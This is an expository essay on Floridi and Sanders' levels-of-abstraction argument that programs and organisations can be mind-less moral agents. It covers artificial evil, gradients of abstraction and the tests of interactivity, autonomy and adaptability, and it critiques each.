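# Mind-less morality: the levels-of-abstraction argument for artificial moral agents

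## Who counted as a moral agent, and what Floridi and Sanders proposed

In ethics, a moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly. An ordinary adult is both. Most people would call a newborn baby only a patient, because adults can wrong it but it cannot wrong anyone. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist, both then at the University of Oxford, argued that some computer programs and organisations are moral agents despite having no minds. They called the position "mind-less morality", meaning moral agency that does not depend on free will, mental states or responsibility.

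Floridi and Sanders set out to loosen the view that a moral agent must intend what it does, understand what it is doing, and have some freedom to do otherwise. This view is attractive because a flood and a man who opens a sluice gate can both drown a village, but only the man has done wrong, and the obvious difference is what he knew, wanted and chose. Anyone who drops these mental conditions needs another explanation of why the flood is not a wrongdoer. Floridi and Sanders trace the question of whether agents have mental states, feelings or emotions back at least to Montaigne and Descartes. They offer their own approach as a complement to that enquiry, so that work on the ethics can continue while the question about minds stays open.

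The mental conditions can be very demanding. *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001) discusses the moral philosopher John Kekes, who counted an action as autonomous only if the agent chooses it, nothing forces the choice, the agent understands its significance, and the agent has judged it favourably against the alternatives. Floridi and Sanders replied that this defines freedom, whereas autonomy normally means self-regulation, and that many human beings would fail the test, as would animals and programs. Kekes still held people who fail it responsible, and refused to excuse them on the principle that "ought" implies "can" (nobody has a duty to do what he is unable to do). Floridi and Sanders preferred to keep the principle and accept that an evil action may have a source that nobody can rightly hold responsible. Much of their 2004 argument follows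 from that choice.

### Two classes, and the gap between them

The 2011 reprint of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* opens with elementary set theory. Let A be the class of agents, which can in principle be the source of moral action, and P the class of patients, which can in principle receive it. The two classes can stand in five relations. They might not overlap at all, which is absurd, since humans are in both. Two other relations allow an agent that is never a patient, and Floridi and Sanders set these aside because such an agent would have to be something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world while nothing affects it. The two serious options are that A and P coincide, as Kant and many Christian ethicists held, or that every agent is a patient but some patients, such as animals, are not agents.

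Floridi and Sanders seem a little quick to set aside the "pure agent". A mail filter that can do harm, but to which nobody owes anything, would be an agent and not a patient, without being supernatural. They avoid this objection only because their wider theory, information ethics, counts everything as a patient to some small degree. Someone who rejects that theory can still accept their account of agents, but will end up with one of the arrangements they ruled out.

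Floridi and Sanders noticed that the class of moral patients had grown while the class of moral agents had not. From the 1960s on, environmental ethicists argued that animals, plants and whole landscapes were moral patients. Meanwhile, secular thought had removed the gods from the class of agents and put nothing in their place. According to Floridi (2013) in *The Ethics of Information*, as the gap widened, moral responsibility increased enormously for individual humans, who had more and more to look after and no new agents to help them.

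Business ethics had partly corrected this by treating partnerships, governments and corporations as agents, so that one could hold a company to account for what it did to a river. But Floridi complains that it still required an agent to be an individual, and to be human or at least reducible to an identifiable collection of humans. The first requirement makes it hard to think about harms that emerge from many small actions, none of them serious alone, and the second rules out programs from the start.

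There can coherently be many moral patients and few moral agents, as in a nursery, so the growth of P is no evidence that A should grow too. The imbalance is a reason to re-examine the membership rules, but changing them needs a separate argument.

### Software with no obvious author

Part of that case came from changes in software around 2000. Floridi and Sanders describe an older arrangement in which an engineer supplied a program to a user, usually on a disk, and answered for its performance, in court if necessary. The web disrupted this arrangement. A program could now arrive during a series of mouse clicks, with no point of sale and no specification, and run on the user's machine without the user's knowledge. Some programs made choices at random, and their engineers were hardly responsible for the results, just as someone who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for what people decide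 by tossing it. Other programs changed with experience. Floridi and Sanders give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say its programmers were only indirectly responsible for the win, because the machine had "learnt" (the quotation marks are theirs) from large volumes of games, and the programmers could not explain its play in the terms that chess players use.

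Floridi (2014), in *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature*, adds that responsibility is also hard to trace among the people who produce software. Most software is written by teams, in which a manager's decision may matter as much as a programmer's. The people who draft the requirements shape the code, and the testers share responsibility for the errors that remain. Teams also use off-the-shelf components from suppliers whose work nobody has checked, and maintainers keep changing the software for years. Floridi concludes that these matters pose "insurmountable difficulties" for the belief that one can always find a human to hold accountable.

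That is probably too strong. Most of the items on the list concern the difficulty of finding out who did what, and better records would help with those, as would a law naming in advance who must pay. Adaptation and randomness raise a different problem, because when a program has changed through use, even a complete history of who wrote which line might not lead to anyone who chose the harmful behaviour or could have foreseen it. If the practical setting supports extending agency at all, it does so mainly because of programs like these.

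### Artificial evil

In their 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders had already named the harm that such programs do "artificial evil." Philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, which human agency produces (war, torture), and natural evil (earthquakes, floods, disease). Technology can move harms from the second category to the first. Floridi and Sanders observe that a future death from smallpox would be a moral evil, because people now have the power to prevent it. They claim that technology also produces artificial evil, which is harm whose source is neither a responsible human being nor nature.

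Floridi and Sanders open with two cases. In the first, an innocent person dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. In the second, a computer-based monitor restarts itself during an operation because its software clashes with something else the hospital is running, and the patient is at greater risk until it comes back on. In their view, calling these cases "bad luck" or a "technical incident" is an admission of ignorance.

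Behind the cases stands a definition. An action is a process that starts with an agent and changes the state of a patient, and it is evil if it can damage the patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. Evil therefore belongs first to actions, and to agents only derivatively, as their source. The definition contains no mental term, so it leaves room from the outset for evil done by something that intends nothing. Floridi and Sanders then sort agents in two ways at once, with these examples:

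| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal, a god | a webbot, an expert system, a software virus, a robot |
| Not autonomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

The terms in this table have looser meanings than Floridi and Sanders gave them in 2004. An "agent" is anything that starts a change in its surroundings, so a flood counts as one. An "autonomous" agent has some control over its own states and pursues its own goals without direct intervention by others. A "webbot" is a program that carries out online tasks for its user, such as filtering mail.

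Floridi and Sanders partly accept the objection that artificial evil is only indirect moral evil, since people made everything in the right-hand column. It holds, in their view, for the bottom row, because pollution depends directly on what people do, and people may as well answer for it. They reject it for the top row because the makers no longer set the rules by which the thing behaves. They compare the makers to parents, who are not normally considered guilty of what their children do.

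By this reasoning, the ambulance case is not an example of the new category. Traffic is in the bottom row, so the death reduces to moral evil after all. The rebooting monitor is not a much better example, since nothing in its description suggests that it regulates itself or has goals. It looks like an ordinary failure of testing. The new category depends on software that adapts, and the paper lists some modest examples from the time, such as programs that learn to detect credit-card fraud or to pick out what a user likes to read.

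The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because a child grows up and can then take the blame instead of its parents, but a program never can. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and say that evil in cyberspace may be "utterly gratuitous", with an agent that causes it and nobody to blame. In 2001 they still used "accountable" and "responsible" more or less interchangeably, which makes the idea hard to state, and distinguishing the two was a large part of their next work.

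Both papers belong to a larger project, information ethics, which Floridi and Sanders present as a kind of environmental ethics based on the data entity instead of life. In Floridi's developed version, everything that exists has some minimal moral worth simply as an informational entity, though weightier concerns can override it. He calls the whole environment of such entities the infosphere, and he calls their destruction or impoverishment entropy, in a metaphysical sense unrelated to heat. Suppose that two worlds are exactly alike, except that in one of them somebody has destroyed a stone and a data file. Floridi holds that the other world is better, if only very slightly, but he rejects as silly the idea that smashing a stone is in itself a moral crime. Many readers will find this view hard to accept, but the argument about agents doesn't seem to depend on it. In the 2013 book Floridi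 explains causing good or evil as lowering or raising entropy, but in the 2014 chapter he gives the same definition without that explanation, and the steps of the argument still follow.

### The 2004 argument in five steps

Others had linked machines and moral agency before Floridi and Sanders, whose references include Danielson's *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992) and "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000) by Allen, Varner and Zinser. Floridi later cited both works in support of the criteria for agency in step 2 below. Step 1 contains the element that he and Sanders called vital.

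The paper appeared in *Minds and Machines* in August 2004 and was reprinted in 2011 in a Cambridge University Press volume edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. Floridi then restated the argument twice alone, in chapter 7 of *The Ethics of Information* (2013) and in the 2014 chapter. Chapter 9 of the 2013 book reworks the paper on artificial evil. By 2014 the view that some or all technological artefacts qualify as moral agents had gained supporters, and Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) described it as a popular position in the philosophy of technology.

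Stripped of its examples and replies to objections, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing is an agent absolutely. Whether a system counts as one depends on the level of abstraction, that is, on the stated set of observable features through which somebody describes it.
2. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment can act on each other), autonomous (it can change state without directly responding to interaction) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state).
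3. Some human-made systems meet all three criteria at a suitable level. A mail filter that learns its user's preferences is one example, and a company is another. These are artificial agents.
4. An agent is a moral agent if it is capable of action that can cause moral good or evil. Some artificial agents are capable of such action, so some artificial agents are moral agents. They are good if their actions all respect a threshold defined on the observables, and evil if some action violates it.
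5. None of this requires free will or mental states. Those bear on responsibility, which is openness to praise or blame. To be accountable, in the sense that Floridi and Sanders give the word, an agent need only be the source of the good or evil. An artificial agent can therefore be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it.

Floods and earthquakes counted as agents in 2001, but not in the later restatements. In these, Floridi says that a description under which a person and an earthquake look alike is too abstract for the purpose, and he uses the criteria of step 2 (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) to tell them apart. The criteria do the job that intention and understanding did on the older view, which was to keep earthquakes out of the class of moral agents, but they apply at a level of abstraction that somebody has chosen.

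## The method of levels of abstraction

Step 1 of the 2004 argument makes agency relative to a level of abstraction. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi (2008) recalls that he and Sanders had to develop the method to define agents, and that its uses in the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science came later. The 2008 paper sets out the definitions in full, and Floridi says readers should regard Sanders as its co-author.

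### From variables to levels

The smallest unit is a typed variable, which is a name together with its type, the set of all values it may take. For example, "Colour" with the type {red, amber, green} is a typed variable. Some descriptions seem to define a variable but give it no coherent values, and Floridi calls these ill-typed. His example is a beautician who depilates exactly those people who do not depilate themselves. She would depilate herself if and only if she did not, so nobody could fill the role.

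A typed variable becomes an observable when somebody states which feature of the system it represents. If Peter and Ann both record people's heights with a variable h, whose type is the rational numbers, but Peter means feet and Ann means metres, they share a typed variable but have different observables. The same person's height is 6 for Peter and about 1.83 for Ann. Despite its name, an observable may represent something that nobody can see or measure, including something the modeller constructed purely for the analysis. Without this freedom, the method would be of little use in ethics. Floridi calls an observable discrete if its type has finitely many values, and analogue otherwise.

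A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi illustrates this with wine. A taster's level includes bouquet, acidity and length, while a buyer's includes maker, vintage, supplier and price. The level for someone running a cellar includes the serving temperature, the years when the wine will be fit to drink, and the number of bottles left.

Despite the word "level", the definition does not rank these three sets, and the taster's level is neither above nor below the buyer's. One level is lower than another only when it describes the same features in more detail, or includes all the other's observables and adds some. Many pairs of levels meet neither condition and so have no ranking.

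### Behaviour

The types of the observables usually allow combinations of values that never occur in the system. For example, if a junction has four traffic lights, each with an observable that can be red, amber or green, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, including four greens at once, which a working junction never shows. The modeller therefore adds a predicate, a condition on the observables that each combination either meets or fails. If the condition is that at least one of the two roads must have both its lights on red, 17 of the 81 combinations meet it. Floridi calls the predicate the behaviour of the system at that level, and a level together with its behaviour is a moderated level.

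The word "behaviour" is slightly misleading here, because the predicate sorts combinations into possible and impossible and need not fix the order in which they occur. A modeller can represent time through the observables, since a type can be as complicated as the modeller likes. For example, Floridi's cellar has an observable that assigns to each year the quality of that year's wine.

Science has long described the behaviour of analogue observables with differential equations, which work because a small change in one quantity normally makes a small change in the rest. With discrete observables, changing a single value can alter everything, so Floridi proposes to approximate a discrete system through a series of levels, each exact in its own terms and more detailed than the last. He compares this method for discrete systems to calculus for analogue ones. The comparison seems generous to the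 method, because calculus can also measure the error in an approximation and Floridi's definitions provide no way to do that.

Leaving observables out can make an orderly system look random. Floridi imagines watching chess with only the files visible, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook that advances along its file seems not to move, a bishop's move looks like a rook's move sideways, and whether a move captures anything appears to be a matter of chance. It appears so only because the ranks, or rows, are hidden. This matters for artificial agents because whether a program seems to act by itself may also depend on which observables are left out.

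Floridi says that combining the view by files with the view by ranks recovers the whole game, but this is true only if every piece has its own name. White pawns on a2 and b3 look the same in both views as white pawns on a3 and b2, so an observer who cannot tell the pawns apart would still not know the position.

### Gradients of abstractions

A gradient of abstractions is meant to keep several descriptions of one system from contradicting each other. It is a finite set of moderated levels with a relation between each pair, which specifies which observations at one level are compatible with which at the other. The relation from the second level to the first must be the inverse of the relation from the first to the second. Where two observables correspond, their values must correspond too, a requirement that Floridi credits to Jesse Hughes.

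The main condition concerns behaviour. Write p for the behaviour at the higher level and q for the behaviour at the lower one, and let R(a, c) hold when the higher-level observation a can go with the lower-level observation c. Then for every c:

q(c) ⇒ ∃a ( R(a, c) ∧ p(a) )

Everything the lower level's behaviour permits must correspond to something the higher level's behaviour permits, so the detailed description may be stricter than the abstract one but not looser. If the lower level only adds observables to those of the higher level, this means that every constraint on the original observables still holds.

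Floridi singles out two kinds of gradient, disjoint and nested. In a disjoint gradient, the levels have no observable in common and all the relations are empty. His example is Cartesian dualism, with one level for the brain and another for the mind. In a nested gradient, each level refines the one before it, and only neighbouring levels have a relation. Each lower-level observation corresponds to exactly one higher-level observation, and each higher-level observation has at least one lower-level counterpart. His example is neuroscience, which proceeds from whole-brain functions, such as kinds of memory, down to how neurons store memories.

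In theory, a modeller can convert either kind into the other. To turn two sets of observables with nothing in common into a nested pair, the modeller keeps the first and replaces the second with the union of both. To reverse this, the modeller removes the smaller set's observables from the larger set.

The definition has a gap when a gradient is disjoint. If R is empty, no a stands in the relation R to any c, so the right-hand side of the condition is false for every c, and a disjoint gradient could satisfy the condition only if its levels permitted nothing. The condition must be meant only for related levels. Adding that restriction is easy, but the condition then does not constrain disjoint gradients, so two unrelated descriptions can fit together badly without breaking any rule.

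### The traffic light

Floridi's standard example of a nested gradient is a single traffic light in Rome. The higher level has one observable, colour, of type {red, amber, green}, and its behaviour permits all three values. This is enough for a driver. Somebody who has to build the light needs a lower level, with an observable wl that stands for wavelength and can be any positive real number. Floridi leaves the limits of the colour bands as symbols, but with some rough figures in nanometres the behaviour at the lower level is:

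(620 ≤ wl ≤ 700) or (585 ≤ wl ≤ 600) or (495 ≤ wl ≤ 570)

The relation between the levels pairs red with the first band, amber with the second and green with the third. A lamp with wavelength 640 satisfies the lower behaviour and corresponds to red, which the higher behaviour permits. The same is true of every other permitted wavelength, so the consistency condition holds. The gradient is also nested, because the bands do not overlap and none is empty.

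The gradient would not be nested if the builder also permitted a lamp at 470, which is blue, because no colour at the higher level corresponds to 470. Someone would have to either forbid the lamp or add blue to the type. Nesting would also fail if the red band began at 590, because a lamp at 595 would then be both red and amber. It would fail too if the builder left out the amber band, because no lamp could then produce amber.

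Moving to a higher level of abstraction loses information. A wavelength of 640 is enough to tell that the light is red, but "red" narrows the wavelength only to between 620 and 700. Neither level includes time, so how long the red phase lasts and whether amber comes before it cannot be answered at either level. Floridi sees it as an advantage of the method that stating the level settles in advance which questions make sense and which can be answered in principle.

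Adopting a level also commits its user to the existence of certain kinds of thing. Anyone who uses the three-colour type assumes that the light is of the Roman kind. In Oxford, red and amber shine together for part of the cycle, so the type needs a fourth value, red-amber. The wavelength level would also need changing, since a single number cannot describe two lamps at once.

### An overheard conversation

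Wavelength is finer than colour, but choosing a level more often means choosing between different interests than between coarse and fine. Floridi illustrates this in his 2014 chapter with three people talking about an object that a listener cannot identify. Anne is a collector who may buy it, Ben tinkers in his spare time, and Carole is an economist.

| Speaker | What the listener hears about the object | Observables |
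|---|---|---|
| Anne | It has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage when not in use, and has had one owner | security, method of storage, owner history |
| Ben | Its engine is not the original, its body has new paint, and its leather is very worn | engine condition, external condition, internal condition |
| Carole | The old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable, and spare parts are expensive | running cost, market value, maintenance cost |

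The object is probably a car, but the three sets of observables would also fit a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. Floridi matches Anne's level to an owner's, Ben's to a mechanic's and Carole's to an insurer's. None of the three is mistaken, and none could correct another by looking harder at the same features. A fourth speaker, Delia, then joins in as a buyer. Her level includes all of Anne's and Ben's observables and is lower, meaning more concrete, than either of theirs.

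No two of the first three levels share an observable. Yet Ben's remark about the engine and Carole's remark about fuel concern the same replacement, and a new engine would change the values of observables at both their levels. Separate observables therefore do not show that the features they describe are independent. This matters for anyone who describes a program at one level for its engineers and at another for the people it affects.

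The 2014 chapter uses "interface" for a collection of levels, which the 2008 paper calls a gradient. But in the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an interface is the set of observables at a single level.

### Formal methods and Kant

The consistency condition comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses discrete mathematics to specify programs and prove things about them. Engineers build complicated systems in layers and must show that each layer correctly implements the one above it. Suppose a specification describes an address book as a set of names, but the program stores it as a numbered list, which has an order that the set lacks. The programmer proves that every operation on the list matches one that the specification allows on the set, so users never need to know about the list. Computer scientists call this kind of proof a simulation.

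Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, explain that they took the property that simulations establish, conformity of behaviour between levels, and made it part of their definition of a gradient. This is reasonable, but a philosopher who calls two descriptions a gradient still has to prove that they conform, as an engineer would. Floridi and Sanders say that they do not work through all the details in their examples. The check takes a minute for the traffic light, but it is hard to see how anyone would begin to do it for a company described once by its accounts and once by what its staff do all day.

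The method's attitude to abstraction also comes from computing. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi starts from Colburn and Shute's (2007) claim that mathematicians abstract by neglecting information and computer scientists by hiding it. He prefers to speak of selecting information, by which he means that the modeller decides what can be observed and therefore known. One of his examples is a database, whose designer chooses the fields before anyone enters a record.

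Floridi also claims Kant as an ancestor of the method. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* Kant set out four "antinomies", pairs of opposed claims that each seem provable: that the world is finite or infinite, that it consists of simple parts or is endlessly divisible, that there is freedom or only natural causation, and that a necessary being exists or everything is contingent. Floridi agrees with Kant that the trouble comes from demanding an unconditioned answer, which in Floridi's terms means asking about a system without fixing a level of abstraction. He rejects both sides of the first two pairs because extent and granularity are features of the level, not of the system. He holds that both sides of the last two might be tenable, since causation and contingency characterise every model we build, while freedom and a necessary being might belong to the system itself. He remains agnostic about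 whether they do.

Floridi does not offer this as scholarship on Kant, and he names the differences himself. Kant located the conditions of knowledge in the structure of the human mind, while Floridi wants them to be public, changeable and possibly conventional. The difference is large because Kant thought nobody could exchange space and time for other forms, and this is part of how he could make knowledge both conditioned and objective. People can change Floridi's levels at will, so he has to find objectivity elsewhere, and he looks for it in our ability to compare levels and rank them for a purpose.

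### Levels of description, not levels of being

Philosophers had used "levels" in several senses, and by 2008 critics were attacking the whole idea. Some philosophers meant layers in reality itself, with atoms at the bottom and perhaps societies at the top. Others meant relations between theories, such as the reduction of one to another. Floridi accepts the criticisms that John Heil and Jonathan Schaffer made of the first view in 2003, and thinks it is probably untenable. He also grants that the second had become controversial. He defends a third view, on which levels belong to the way somebody observes or interprets a system.

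Floridi therefore objects to some well-known schemes that resemble his own. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished what an information-processing system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries the algorithm out. This scheme, like Daniel Dennett's three explanatory "stances", could be written as a gradient with three levels. Floridi's objection is that their proponents tend to treat a level of analysis as the right one because it matches how the system is organised, without explaining why that organisation is the right one to pick out. He wants them to choose the level openly and defend the choice.

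Even if levels are only ways of describing, Floridi argues that the data constrain them. He regards a model as a design, rather than a discovery or an invention, and it has to work with the data as a building has to work with its materials. He borrows two tests from software engineering. Validation checks whether the gradient meets its makers' goals, and verification checks whether each step in building it is consistent with the steps before. Passing both tests does not prove that a model copies the world, but Floridi thinks that nobody can hope for more.

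This position means that Floridi can't settle a dispute about an artificial agent by appealing to the agent's own true level. Someone who believes in layers of reality could say that a mail filter is an agent at one level of description and a mere mechanism at another, and then ask which description matches the layer where the filter really belongs. Floridi can't ask that question, though he can still object that a description is inaccurate or useless for ethics.

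Some of Floridi's readers wanted to restore the stronger doctrine that reality itself has levels. Brenner (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction; Levels of Reality*, argues that these real levels, each with its own laws, can support Floridi's levels of description, and that the two should be used together. His argument depends on his own logic, which he applies to physical processes and which treats opposition as inherent in energy. It gives readers who doubt that logic no reason to accept real levels, and Floridi's definitions work without them.

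### Annotations, functors and a doubt about minds

The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen made a more practical criticism in 2014. He accepted Floridi's method but argued that a set of observables is not enough, and that each level should also carry annotations. These would stand outside the formal definition and specify what perspective to take on the level. He wanted them to express the level's meaning and clarify how it relates to other levels.

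Floridi had already met part of this demand. Each of his observables includes a statement of what it represents, and he admits that this statement has to remain informal, because a reader couldn't tell what a level was about if it contained only the symbols x, y and z. But each statement covers a single observable, and the definition includes no account of why someone grouped these observables together. In the car example, that information comes from the words "owner", "mechanic" and "insurer", which appear only in the surrounding prose. If a thief attended to security, storage and owner history, the thief's level would be the same as Anne's.

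With annotations, they would be two levels, and the theory of agents would change too. "This program is an agent at level L" would become "this program is an agent at level L, adopted for purpose P". The longer claim gives a critic more to examine. Someone who suspects that a company has described its software as an agent to shift the blame could point to the stated purpose, which is not part of the level under the 2008 definition. Floridi says that people develop models for some purpose, so he would lose little by stating it.

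Van Leeuwen also gave an example, drawn from abstract machines, in which the number of levels has no upper bound. This example does not fit easily with Floridi's definition of a gradient as a finite set of levels. Floridi had noted that infinite sets of levels are useful for analogue systems, but left them aside.

Gobbo and Benini (2012), in *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing*, reformulate the method in category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. They call one description abstract relative to another if a functor, a map that preserves the arrows and how they combine, leads from the concrete description to the abstract one. In their simplest case, the concrete description has three states (before, during and after a computation) and two arrows, input and output. The abstract description merges the states into one and the arrows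 into a single arrow, "compute".

They prefer this to set theory because the functor keeps track of where it came from, so a programmer looking for an error can recover the hidden details. Their worry that a relation between sets loses this information seems overstated for gradients, which keep both levels and the relation between them. One can go back from red to its band of wavelengths, though not to the exact wavelength, which no functor could restore from the word "red" either.

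Floridi himself raises the most serious doubt when he says he does not know whether every complex system can be analysed at finer and finer levels. He mentions the mind and society as two that perhaps cannot. This is awkward because he and Sanders devised the method to compare people, companies and programs. The doubt only slightly weakens the claim that a company is an agent, since that claim needs only one level at which the company passes the tests. It matters more to the objection that a closer look would show the company to be only its staff following instructions. That objection assumes a lower level that connects with the first, and a company may not have one.

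## Three tests for being an agent: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

The definitions of levels cover which combinations of values a system may show, but an agent must act, so Floridi and Sanders also needed a way to describe change. They used the transition system, a standard computer science model for anything that changes state.

### States and transitions

A system's state, at a given level, consists of the values its observables have at one instant. When any of those values changes, the system makes a transition to a new state. A transition system consists of a non-empty set S of states and a family of transitions. Each transition is a relation on S, meaning a set of pairs (s, s′) such that the system can go from state s to state s′. If the same s is paired with more than one s′, the transition is non-deterministic, because the starting state does not determine the next state.

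Floridi expects most non-determinism to arise from observables that the level of abstraction leaves out. *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* gives the example of the object, probably a car, that Anne the collector was discussing. In this example, the car's state records where it is, whether the engine is running, whether the anti-theft device is on, who has owned it, and whether it is in use. Putting it in the garage changes the location, stops the engine and turns on the device, but doesn't change the list of owners. It doesn't determine whether the car is in use afterwards, because the driver may have gone to bed or may still be sitting in it listening to the radio.

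Floridi calls a transition external, and treats it as an interaction, if it takes input from the environment or yields output to it. Otherwise he calls it internal. Garaging the car is external because it takes a driver as input and gives out energy.

The same transition can be internal at one level and external at another. Suppose observers record the car's speed but not the time, the petrol consumption or the position of the accelerator. When the car speeds up to 60 miles per hour, they see a change of state with no input, so the transition is internal. If they add the accelerator's position as an input, the same change is a response to the driver's foot, so it is external.

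Recording more detail about a system can never turn an external transition into an internal one, because the inputs already recorded are still there. But it can reveal new internal transitions. An observer who records only a parked car's speed sees no change, while one who also records its battery charge sees the charge slowly fall with nobody touching the car. Recording more detail can therefore either remove or create the appearance that a system acts by itself.

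### From the earthquake to the three criteria

Floridi begins by asking what makes a human being, Jan, an agent of any kind, leaving morality aside. His first, minimal answer is that Jan is a system in an environment and starts a change in that environment, affects it or exerts power over it. At this level, which Floridi labels LoA1, Jan does not differ from an earthquake, since both change their surroundings.

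Floridi does not accept earthquakes as agents, so he adds observables until they distinguish a person from an earthquake, but stops well before he reaches a full description of a person. He says that theories that count gods as agents start from the human level or a lower one, whereas he works in the opposite direction and adds as few observables as he can.

Floridi does not claim that the three tests strictly define an agent. In his view, a chemical compound can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, and so can a whale, but only because everyone silently accepts the level at which biologists classify animals. Agents have no such agreed level. He follows Alan Turing, who did not try to define intelligence in general, but fixed a level (a typed conversation, with response times) and then stated what a machine had to do at that level to pass. Floridi calls this an "effective characterisation".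 He says only that the right level for agents is "probably" one that includes interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

Interactivity requires only that a system and its environment can act on each other. This is a low standard, and Floridi's examples include the input or output of a value and the gravitational force between two bodies. An interactive system has external transitions, but external transitions don't always involve mutual action, because a transition that only produces output also counts as external. A wall clock, for example, affects the people who read it but receives no input from them.

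An autonomous system can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. These changes are internal transitions, so the system must have at least two states.

A system is adaptable if its interactions can change its transition rules. An observer could then regard it as learning from experience how to operate. For example, a mail filter might bin every message with three or more suspicious phrases until its user retrieves one from the bin, and from then on bin only messages with four or more. Retrieving the message changed the filter's transition rule, whereas binning a message changes only its state.

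The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines adaptability more briefly, as the ability to change the transition rules. This definition does not require interactions to cause the change, and the omission affects which objects qualify.

Floridi moves from the earthquake to the three criteria without testing the earthquake against them. An earthquake ends too quickly to learn anything, but the fault that produces it is a lasting system. The fault seems interactive, because its tremors move buildings and people can set off tremors by filling a reservoir nearby. It seems autonomous, because it also slips when nobody on the surface has observed a trigger. It even seems adaptable to someone who records only tremors, because smaller slips become more frequent for a while after a large one, as if a tremor had changed the rule for later tremors. At that level of abstraction, the fault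 appears to pass all three tests. If the observables also include the stress in the rock, the change of rule becomes an ordinary change of state under fixed physical laws. The criteria therefore exclude the fault only at a suitably chosen level, which makes them weaker than Floridi's use of the earthquake suggests.

### Rules stored in the state

Floridi adds that adaptability "may follow" from interactivity and autonomy if a system's transition rules are part of its internal state and observers can see them at the chosen level. The reasoning seems to be that a system with the first two properties can change its state, which could include changing its rules. Adaptability doesn't necessarily follow, because the system's transitions might never change the part of the state that holds the rules.

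Whether the filter is adaptable depends on what counts as its rule. Suppose the level of abstraction includes k, the number of suspicious phrases needed to bin a message. When the user rescues a message, k rises from 3 to 4. If the rule is "bin at three", the rule has changed and the filter is adaptable. But the rule could equally be "bin a message if it has at least k suspicious phrases, and add one to k whenever the user rescues something". That rule never changes, so on this reading the filter is not adaptable.

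Floridi's remark fits the first reading, but he adopts the second when he denies that Menace, a machine that learns noughts and crosses, is adaptable once its workings are in view. These positions are hard to combine because both treat the rules as visible in the state, yet he takes this to support adaptability in the remark and to rule it out for Menace. Perhaps he can keep both if the modeller may decide how much of the system's operation to call "the rule" and how much to call "the state". But the modeller would have to make that choice in addition to choosing the observables, and the definition of a level does not determine it.

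### Eight combinations on camera

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, and Floridi looks for an example of each. To keep the comparison fair, he judges them all at the same level of abstraction, which is what an ordinary video camera records in about 30 seconds. The verdicts below come from his 2013 book. He explains few of them, so most of the reasons in the last column are reconstructions.

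| Object | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no | It lies still and nothing visibly affects it |
| No example | no | no | yes | Floridi finds such a thing hard to conceive at this level |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no | It swings with nobody pushing it, always in the same way |
| Solar system, closed system | no | yes | yes | Nothing enters or leaves, but the parts alter one another's motion |
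| Postbox, mill | yes | no | no | Letters or grain go in, and otherwise nothing happens |
| Thermostat (a disputed placing) | yes | no | yes | It adjusts the heating as the room warms or cools |
| Juggernaut | yes | yes | no | It rolls on and crushes whatever is in its way |
| Human being | yes | yes | yes | A person responds, acts unprompted and learns |

The juggernaut is the huge vehicle that carries a statue of the Hindu god Vishnu in an annual procession. Only the human being has all three properties and is therefore an agent at this level of abstraction. The rock's lack of all three also depends on the camera. The rock interacts with its surroundings by reflecting light, but only a much finer level of abstraction would include that. Weather also wears the rock away over centuries, so it would count as interactive in a long enough film.

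Several of the other entries are also wrong if judged as strictly. No camera could film the whole solar system, and nothing in it would visibly move in 30 seconds. Worshippers pull the juggernaut with ropes, so if the ropes are in shot, it moves in response to the pull and isn't autonomous.

Human beings are the most awkward case. To see adaptability, an observer needs to see a person act by one rule, then interact with something, then act by a different rule. A cook who burns a hand on a pan and reaches for a cloth the next time might show this within half a minute, but most people watched for half a minute do not. Somebody asleep might fail every test except autonomy, which breathing would satisfy. The verdict "yes, yes, yes" for humans seems to rest on what everyone already knows about people, which Floridi explicitly says this level of abstraction leaves out.

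Part of the trouble is that all three criteria concern what a system "can" do, but a film shows only what it did. Floridi insists that observers judge each property only from the observables, so he needs to explain how much observed behaviour is enough to show an ability. For games like noughts and crosses, he can appeal to statistics over many rounds, but 30 seconds of film rarely provides comparable evidence.

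The solar system is listed as adaptable but not interactive, which contradicts the longer definition. By that definition, a system is adaptable if its *interactions* can change its rules, so a system with no interactions cannot be adaptable. For the same reason, the row without an example is impossible at every level of abstraction, not merely hard to fill at this one. The short wording of 2004 would let the solar system count as adaptable, but it would also include a clock that runs slower as its spring weakens, though the clock has learnt nothing. Since Floridi wants adaptability to capture learning from experience, he would do better to keep the longer wording and drop the solar system as an example.

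Richard Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, criticises the way Floridi and Sanders use all three criteria, and finds their examples "particularly problematic". He also systematically tabulates how interaction, autonomy and adaptability relate, to suggest where Floridi and Sanders could strengthen the connections. The connections do need attention, because under the longer wording interactivity adds almost nothing to adaptability except that the agent and its environment must act on each other. Autonomy, however, remains independent of adaptability. A pendulum is autonomous but not adaptable. A vending machine that raises its price after every tenth sale is adaptable if observers cannot see its counter, because its pricing rule changes with sales, but it is not autonomous, because it does nothing until somebody puts in a coin.

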